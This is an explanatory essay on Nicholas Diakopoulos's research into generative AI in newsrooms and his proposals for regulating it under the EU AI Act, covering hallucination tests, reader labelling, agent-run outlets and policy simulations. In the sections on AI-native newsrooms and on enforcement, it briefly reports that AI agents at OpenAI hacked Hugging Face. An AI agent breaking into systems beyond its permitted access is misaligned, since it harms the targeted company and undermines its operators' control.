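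Diakopoulos and his co-authors recommended more concrete guidelines for specific tasks, along with training and working routines that put the guidelines into practice. They also called for systematic tests of the tools, research into which tasks benefit from them, and editing interfaces that make outputs easier to check, for instance by showing the source of each number.

The study describes late 2023, before most of today's systems existed. In the second half of 2024, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed a larger group of 1,004 British journalists and found that 56 per cent used AI at work at least weekly and 16 per cent had never done so. The surveys are not directly comparable, because the British one asked about AI in general and about the journalists' own use, but they suggest that AI had become a regular part of many journalists' work within about a year.

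### Measuring the errors

Diakopoulos had already started the Generative AI in the Newsroom project in 2023. It publishes experiments and advice from researchers and journalists. His lab has since run several tests of the kind that the Associated Press study recommended.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Nick Hagar, Diakopoulos and a colleague asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions a reporter might have about 300 documents on TikTok's legal and political troubles in the United States. They varied how specific the questions were and how many documents the tools received, then checked the answers sentence by sentence. Thirty per cent of answers contained at least one hallucination, a statement the documents did not support. The rate was about 40 per cent for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 per cent for NotebookLM, a Google product designed for questions about a user's own documents.

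The tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often they described a source in a way the documents did not justify, or presented somebody's opinion as fact. An editor can quickly look up a wrong number, but must read the original passage to notice that a tool has dropped the attribution from a lawyer's claim. Models have improved since 2025, so the rates are probably out of date, but a newsroom can repeat the test with its own documents and current tools.

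A 2024 pilot study by Sachita Nishal, Eric Lee and Diakopoulos gave GPT-4 an easier task: finding and defining jargon in the abstracts of scientific papers for readers with different levels of knowledge. GPT-4 found most of the terms that readers had marked as jargon. The researchers had expected extra context to improve its definitions, but they were slightly more accurate when it was given only the abstract than when it was also given passages retrieved from the full paper.

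General benchmarks, the tests AI companies use to advertise new models, would not have revealed either result. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), including Diakopoulos, therefore asked 23 practitioners, mostly from American newsrooms, to help design tests for journalism. At a day-long workshop, small groups discussed six uses, including summarising and fact-checking, and six values, including accuracy and accountability. Participants found it hard to turn a value into a number and to reconcile the needs of different people in a newsroom. The researchers then built a prototype "cookbook" to help newsrooms write their own tests, starting with extracting information from documents. This fits Diakopoulos's view that journalists should set the standards, though a small local paper may have nobody with the time to run the tests.

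### Telling readers

Before chatbots, Diakopoulos had already studied what readers should know about automated news. He and Tetyana Lokot examined 238 news bots on Twitter, automated accounts that posted news and information. Most passed on material from elsewhere, often about a narrow subject or a particular place. Many did not identify themselves as bots or make clear where their material came from, so a reader could not easily tell who was responsible for an error.

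His position on labelling follows from his five disclosure categories, one of which is whether an algorithm is being used. He thinks readers should learn this alongside the story and be able to look up the data, the model and its known errors if they want to know more. He also holds people responsible for what the system produces. Respondents to the Associated Press survey agreed. They gave editors and managers the most responsibility for using generative AI ethically, followed by executives and reporters, and put technology vendors near the bottom.

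Deciding which uses need a label is harder. If a newsroom labels every story in which AI transcribed an interview or suggested a headline, nearly every story may soon carry a label and readers will learn little from it. If it labels only stories that AI wrote, it leaves out stories in which AI chose the sources. The survey's respondents wanted guidelines to specify which uses to disclose, and the researchers supported more concrete rules but didn't specify those uses themselves.

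Labels can also reduce trust in a newsroom. *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon, tested them on 1,483 Americans using AI-generated articles. On average, people trusted news labelled as AI-generated less, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or fair. The loss was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism, who are likely to be a newspaper's best customers. It largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources used to generate it. These findings support Diakopoulos's preference for more than a bare notice, but they also show why a publisher might avoid labelling at all.

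### Newsrooms run by agents

By late 2026 some publishers had handed AI much more than the routine tasks. Kahn (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* that the database Jindex.ai lists about 30 "AI-native" outlets. These outlets use AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to research, write and check stories.

RuntimeWire, an American outlet founded in May 2026, reported before Wired and major newspapers that AI agents at OpenAI had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its founder, Ryan Merket, spotted the disclosure in the live transcript of a conference talk and gave it to RuntimeWire's own agents, which compared it with other records. The first version of the story appeared about six minutes later. Merket decided that the disclosure was news, and every article carries his byline because he is responsible for it. The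 work is still hybrid, but one person and a set of agents did what a reporter, a researcher and an editor might have done before.

The Italian outlet Redazione Zero goes further. Agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather the news each morning, others select and write the stories, and separate AI verifiers can block publication. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and accepts responsibility, but does not review stories before they appear. He forbids crime and court reporting and any medical advice, because mistakes there could do the most harm. Salmeri has written editorial values into a system, as Diakopoulos asked journalists to do. But if writing the rules is enough to make a newsroom hybrid, almost no newsroom could count against the thesis. Diakopoulos's 2019 forecast was about the daily work of reporters and editors, which no person does at Redazione Zero.

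Daily News, a company launched in October 2026, lets people run local papers filled with AI-written articles, most of them based on public meetings and documents. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* counted 45 papers on the platform, 34 of them with a human editor. One editor, a part-time lawyer, ran three papers in the San Francisco Bay Area and spent four to six hours a day on them. The 11 papers without an editor carry a notice saying so, which is clearer than many labels.

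Many of these outlets may serve places that no reporter covered before, and so replace nobody. They also depend on transcripts, records and other people's reporting, and somebody still has to persuade a frightened witness to talk. Judging their accuracy would require a count of errors, not just a founder's description of the safeguards. Still, the outlets show that software can now produce a publication from start to finish, which Diakopoulos considered a distant prospect in 2019.

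Established newsrooms look more like his forecast. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that more than 100 of the newspaper's journalists asked an AI tool for searching the Epstein files about 4,500 questions between February and mid-June 2026. As in the Atlanta investigation, software searches the documents and reporters pursue what it finds. Other publishers are cutting staff. According to a franceinfo headline in White's October 2026 media roundup, a French journalists' union condemned 400 job cuts in favour of AI at the newspaper group EBRA. The link to AI is the union's description, and publishers also cut jobs for other reasons, but cuts on this scale are hard to reconcile with stable employment.

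Some critics doubt that people stay in control even when they keep their jobs. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*. The interviewees let AI change the form of a story, such as its length, but wanted to decide its meaning themselves. Yet the tools they had set up for their own research also affected which sources they saw. If a reporter asks an AI tool for experts on a new rent law, for example, and it suggests five economists and no tenants' group, an editor can approve an accurate article without learning that tenants were left out. Sixteen interviews cannot show how often this happens, but Diakopoulos had raised the same problem about algorithms that divert attention. It also weakens the case for relying on human approval, which under the EU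 AI Act can exempt a text from labelling.

*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviews 209 works and concludes that editorial authority is moving from journalists to language models and the companies that supply them. Journalists come to defer to the models because the output sounds authoritative and arrives in the middle of their normal work, while the suppliers gain power over how newsrooms operate. The review gives reasons to expect this shift but does not measure how far it has gone. If it is right, a newsroom can keep all its editors and still lose much of its editorial judgement, and counting jobs or automatable hours will not show that loss.

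Tom Rosenstiel, a journalism professor at the University of Maryland, thinks the press should adopt AI anyway, and argues for it in his book *The Next Journalism* (2026). If serious journalists stay away, he told Columbia Journalism Review in *Should the press "run toward" AI?*, people without their ethics or standards will move in. The new outlets give this warning some support, since technology entrepreneurs founded RuntimeWire, Redazione Zero and Daily News. Rosenstiel wants newsrooms to use AI to combine public data for their communities and to find false claims worth checking, but says he is "not advocating having AI write stories". His position is close to Diakopoulos's.

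A newsroom that adopted AI early would still depend on its suppliers. It could write its own rules and tests, but if it rented its model, the supplier could change the model or the price. In the 2023 survey, no respondents raised dependence on large technology companies as an ethical concern, and Diakopoulos and his co-authors thought the omission worth investigating.

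## How does he think generative AI should be regulated, and how have his proposals fared?

Diakopoulos set out his views on regulating generative AI in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, a short February 2023 essay written with Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam. ChatGPT was less than three months old, and the European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued that the draft wrongly assumed that the provider of a system like ChatGPT knows what it is for.

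### Sorting systems by purpose

The draft took a risk-based approach, in which a company's duties depended on the risk class of its system's intended use. It banned a few practices outright. Systems intended for the high-risk areas listed in an annex, such as recruitment, had to meet requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty was to tell people that they were dealing with AI. Companies had no duties for most other systems.

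The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its version on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. By the time of the essay, the draft had provisions on general-purpose AI, which can serve many purposes its provider did not specify in advance. Under those provisions, the European Commission would work out later how the high-risk rules would apply to such AI.

Helberger and Diakopoulos thought that generative AI differed from earlier systems because it had no fixed context and was used on a larger scale. Anyone who can write a sentence can use ChatGPT, and it already had 100 million active users. They concluded that sorting such a system by intended use would go wrong in one of two ways.

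If the high-risk duties begin only when an employer asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, they come too late, because any bias in the training data already affects that use and every other. The draft even let a provider opt out by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, and did not make clear what the employer would then have to do. The alternative was to treat every general-purpose system as high-risk because somebody might use it to rank applicants. A company offering a chatbot for writing poems would then have the same duties as one selling recruitment software.

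### The three proposals

Helberger and Diakopoulos first proposed a separate "general-risk" category, with duties designed for systems that have no fixed purpose. These duties would cover what they call extraction fairness, meaning the legal and moral concerns about using people's work as training data on a huge scale without their knowledge, authorisation, acknowledgement or compensation. The draft's data rules dealt mainly with completeness, accuracy and bias, so a dataset could meet all three standards and still consist of novels used without their writers' permission.

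Helberger and Diakopoulos also wanted providers of very large generative models to check regularly for systemic risks, meaning risks of harm to society at large, and to reduce them. Members of the European Parliament were reportedly trying to add deepfakes, and AI texts that readers could mistake for human writing, to the high-risk list. The two researchers doubted that authenticity was the main problem. They also worried about factual mistakes, people relying on ChatGPT for legal advice, cheaper disinformation and regulators with more cases than they could handle. Since nobody could list all the risks in advance, they modeled their proposal on Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep assessing how their services may harm fundamental rights and society.

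Their last proposal was that regulators should check whether the contract terms AI providers set for customers were fair and adequate. OpenAI had made its own list of riskier uses, including news, healthcare and finance, and imposed extra obligations on customers in those fields. The provider of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, banned its use for medical advice. Helberger and Diakopoulos considered such terms useful, but pointed out that a company can also use them to push liability onto a weaker customer.

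### What the Act now requires

The Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. It covers any model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks ["regardless of the way the model is placed on the market"], according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The duties therefore no longer depend on someone putting the model to a high-risk use. Article 53, in the European Commission's official online text, requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

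This is close to the general-risk category, but it applies only to models. The Act still sorts the systems built on them by intended use. The Act also keeps a narrower form of the opt-out. Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted, a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses need not help a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one. The provider of the underlying model still has the duties in Article 53.

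The rules on training data meet only part of the demand for extraction fairness. Authors can reserve their rights, and the provider's copyright policy must respect this, but authors who don't reserve them are not asked for permission. The public summary gives creators some information about what a model was trained on, though it need not list individual works. Article 53 does not require providers to acknowledge or pay creators.

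The Act also adopts the idea of monitoring systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by simulated attacks, to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whereas the first criterion under Article 51 of the AI Act is a model's capabilities. These are presumed to be high enough if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

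For example, the Act presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, even if it has only a thousand users. It does not presume this of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations that has 100 million users, although the Commission can designate that model as posing systemic risk and may consider its number of users when it does. The scale of use, which Helberger and Diakopoulos had stressed, is therefore only a secondary test.

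The DSA also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits every year, which the AI Act does not require of model providers. This is a substantial gap for Diakopoulos, who has long argued for outside testing. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, adds that the Act does not specify what counts as adequate mitigation, and that this gives providers power and makes them harder to supervise. A code of practice supplies some of the detail, but signing it is voluntary.

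The proposal on contracts has fared worst. Providers must tell the companies that build on their models which uses they permit, but no regulator has to check whether those terms are fair. Article 25 lets the Commission's AI Office recommend template contract terms, but companies don't have to use them. Individual users must rely mainly on ordinary consumer law.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests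 for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The essay's worry about overwhelmed regulators still looks reasonable. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He is quoted in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The article also describes a new channel for companies to complain about the providers of the models they use, and reports that the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The model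 rules, which were not in the original draft, are therefore in force before the high-risk rules that the draft was built around.

The law that made this change, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves partly towards the essay's position and partly away from it. It keeps the provider's intended purpose as the test of whether AI in a product is a safety component. But it bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies even to a system made for other purposes if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

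### A less favourable reading

The essay and the Act are similar, but this does not show that one influenced the other. The draft already mentioned general-purpose AI when the essay appeared, and Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, connects the final rules with the rapid spread of generative AI, which legislators could see for themselves. The Act also kept its old risk classes and added the rules for general-purpose models alongside them. One could conclude that the risk-based approach needed supplementing but was never as unsuitable as Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested.

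Other lawyers disputed the emphasis on providers. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that regulation should generally focus on concrete high-risk applications, not on the model. There is a good argument for this, because an employer, for example, knows the job, the applicants and the local law, whereas a model provider asked to foresee thousands of uses may produce a long, generic risk report. But the employer cannot fix biased training data or ask novelists for permission to use their work. Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore have the stronger case on problems that originate in training, while their critics have the stronger case on harms that depend on where people use the system.

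Helberger and Diakopoulos also wrote an article for media scholars, *The European AI Act and How It Matters for Research into AI in Media and Journalism* (2023). Under the final Act, most newsroom uses of AI are not high-risk, so the main rule for publishers is Article 50, on transparency. It requires them to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Article 50 does not specify how thorough the review must be. Media scholars could help regulators decide this by studying how editors check AI drafts.

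### Writing stories about future harm

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so applying it requires anticipating harms. Diakopoulos's method for this is scenario writing, in which people write short, plausible stories about the future to identify possible harms. He and the ethicist Deborah Johnson used it before ChatGPT existed, in a study of how deepfakes might affect the 2020 US presidential election. They wrote eight scenarios and used them to identify harms to the people who see a deepfake, the people it depicts and the election itself. Their proposed remedies included media literacy, better verification, help for victims and limits on how far platforms spread deepfakes.

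Two experts can easily miss harms that other people would notice. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) therefore asked 156 residents of EU countries, for *Anticipating Impacts*, to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news environment in five years. A third of the writers were news consumers, a third worked in technology and a third had experience in journalism, marketing or creative writing. The researchers discarded 20 stories as off-topic and 17 because they suspected a chatbot had written them, which left 119.

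They sorted the harms into ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education. Poorer media quality appeared in nearly every story. Other concerns varied by group. For example, news consumers wrote more about well-being, and technology workers more about security. Nobody mentioned AI's environmental harms, which experts often raise, though the instructions had directed the writers towards news.

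Misinformation was a central topic in all three groups. In some stories, a political party or other malicious actor deliberately spread fake news, while in others a newsroom under economic pressure published an AI system's mistakes without checking them. This supports the essay's point that fake authenticity is only part of the problem, since readers can't judge whether a story is true from a label saying it is AI-generated.

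The researchers also asked whether compulsory labelling would change each writer's story. "Highly effective" was the most common answer in every group, but only 34 to 44 per cent gave it. Among the content creators, 29 per cent expected no effect. Sceptics thought readers would stop noticing labels, as smokers do with warnings on cigarette packets, and that people spreading fake news would leave them off. The writers were mostly white and well educated, and the researchers had asked them for negative effects, so the stories can't be used to estimate how likely the harms they describe are.

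### Rewriting the stories under a transparency law

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, tried to estimate how much a transparency law would help. They had GPT-4 write stories set in the United States in 2029, each about one of the 50 specific harms from the earlier study. They gave it the text of the Act's Article 50 and told it to rewrite each story as if that law were in force. After two of the researchers removed harms that GPT-4 could not depict properly, 117 pairs of stories remained. The researchers recruited 234 people in the United States and assigned six of them to each pair to rate both versions.

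On a scale of 1 to 5, the original stories averaged 3.66 for severity, and the rewritten ones scored 0.38 lower. For stories about fake news, the average fell by 0.78 from 4.56. The researchers found no significant change for education, security or social cohesion, but they had only six pairs of stories each for education and security, so they could have missed a modest effect in those two areas.

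The method's weakness is that whether the law works depends on how GPT-4 writes the story. In one original story, an AI system invents a scandal that drives a politician out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" tag and readers pay attention to the fact-check. The raters found this version less severe, but GPT-4 had written it so that the publisher complies and readers notice, which the sceptics in the earlier study doubted would happen. The ratings therefore measure how people react to a story in which the law succeeds. They could still help identify harms for which even a successful label seems to make little difference.

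### Simulating packages of measures

In May 2026 Barnett, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos extended the method from one law to combinations of measures. They studied political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. Members of the public had proposed the measures after reading stories about these harms. The 31 measures for political manipulation included "news publishers should be transparent about any use of AI". A government can adopt or reject each one, so there are about 2.1 billion possible packages.

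Barnett and colleagues gave each package a score:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The weights α, β and γ express how much a policymaker cares about each component. For harm reduction, a language model rewrote three stories as if the government had adopted the package, and another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated them as members of the public might. Severity counted for 65 per cent of this component and the number of people affected for 35 per cent. A package that cut the severity rating by 1.28 points and the rating for people affected by 1.08 would therefore get 0.65 × 1.28 + 0.35 × 1.08 = 1.21. The researchers rated the cost of each measure from 1 to 3, or marked the measure as unviable. For public support, they multiplied people's agreement with a measure (up to 7) by the priority they gave it (up to 3). They put all the components on a common scale before adding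 them up.

Nobody could test two billion packages this way, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with a set of random packages, combines those that score well, makes a few random changes and repeats the process until the scores stop improving. It finds good packages but may miss the best one. Averaged over the three harms, the results depended heavily on the weights:

| What counted | Average number of measures | Fall in severity (5-point scale) |
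|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and support equally | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

The algorithm chose only one or two measures when the weights were equal. When it counted only harm, it chose about ten more and reduced severity by a further 0.48 points, but the researchers had called some of the extra measures unviable, including making it illegal to misrepresent facts with AI. The second row is more useful to a government because it shows that three affordable measures achieved almost as much as eleven chosen without regard to cost.

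Equal weights produced such small packages partly because the formula adds up the costs of the measures but averages their public support. Transparency by news publishers has a cost of 1 and a support score of 19.74. If a government also has schools teach digital literacy, which has a cost of 3 and a support score of 18.04, the total cost rises from 1 to 4 and average support falls to 18.89. The second measure therefore counts against the package on both cost and support, even though the public likes it, and only a large reduction in harm can make up for this.

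The reductions in harm are also suspiciously large. For political manipulation, the equally weighted package contained only one measure, that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data. This alone seems unlikely to do much to stop a determined propagandist. As in the 2024 study, the simulation measures perceived harm in stories written by a language model that has been told the policy exists.

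The human ratings behind the simulation are also inconsistent. In the 2024 dataset, which the researchers used to develop o3-mini's instructions, agreement between raters was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore had 109 more people rate 18 stories, with about 36 people rating each story. o3-mini's severity ratings correlated well with the average human ratings (0.79), so the model can predict average opinion even though individuals differ widely.

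Only the paper's four authors rated the costs, and any one of them could rule a measure out. They judged it technically unfeasible, for instance, for social media companies to label every AI-generated post, since nobody can reliably detect them all. Article 50 instead requires providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce. A different panel might have kept a version of the labeling measure. Barnett and colleagues recommend that policymakers use their own experts and a representative sample of the public, and treat the resulting packages as candidates for further study.
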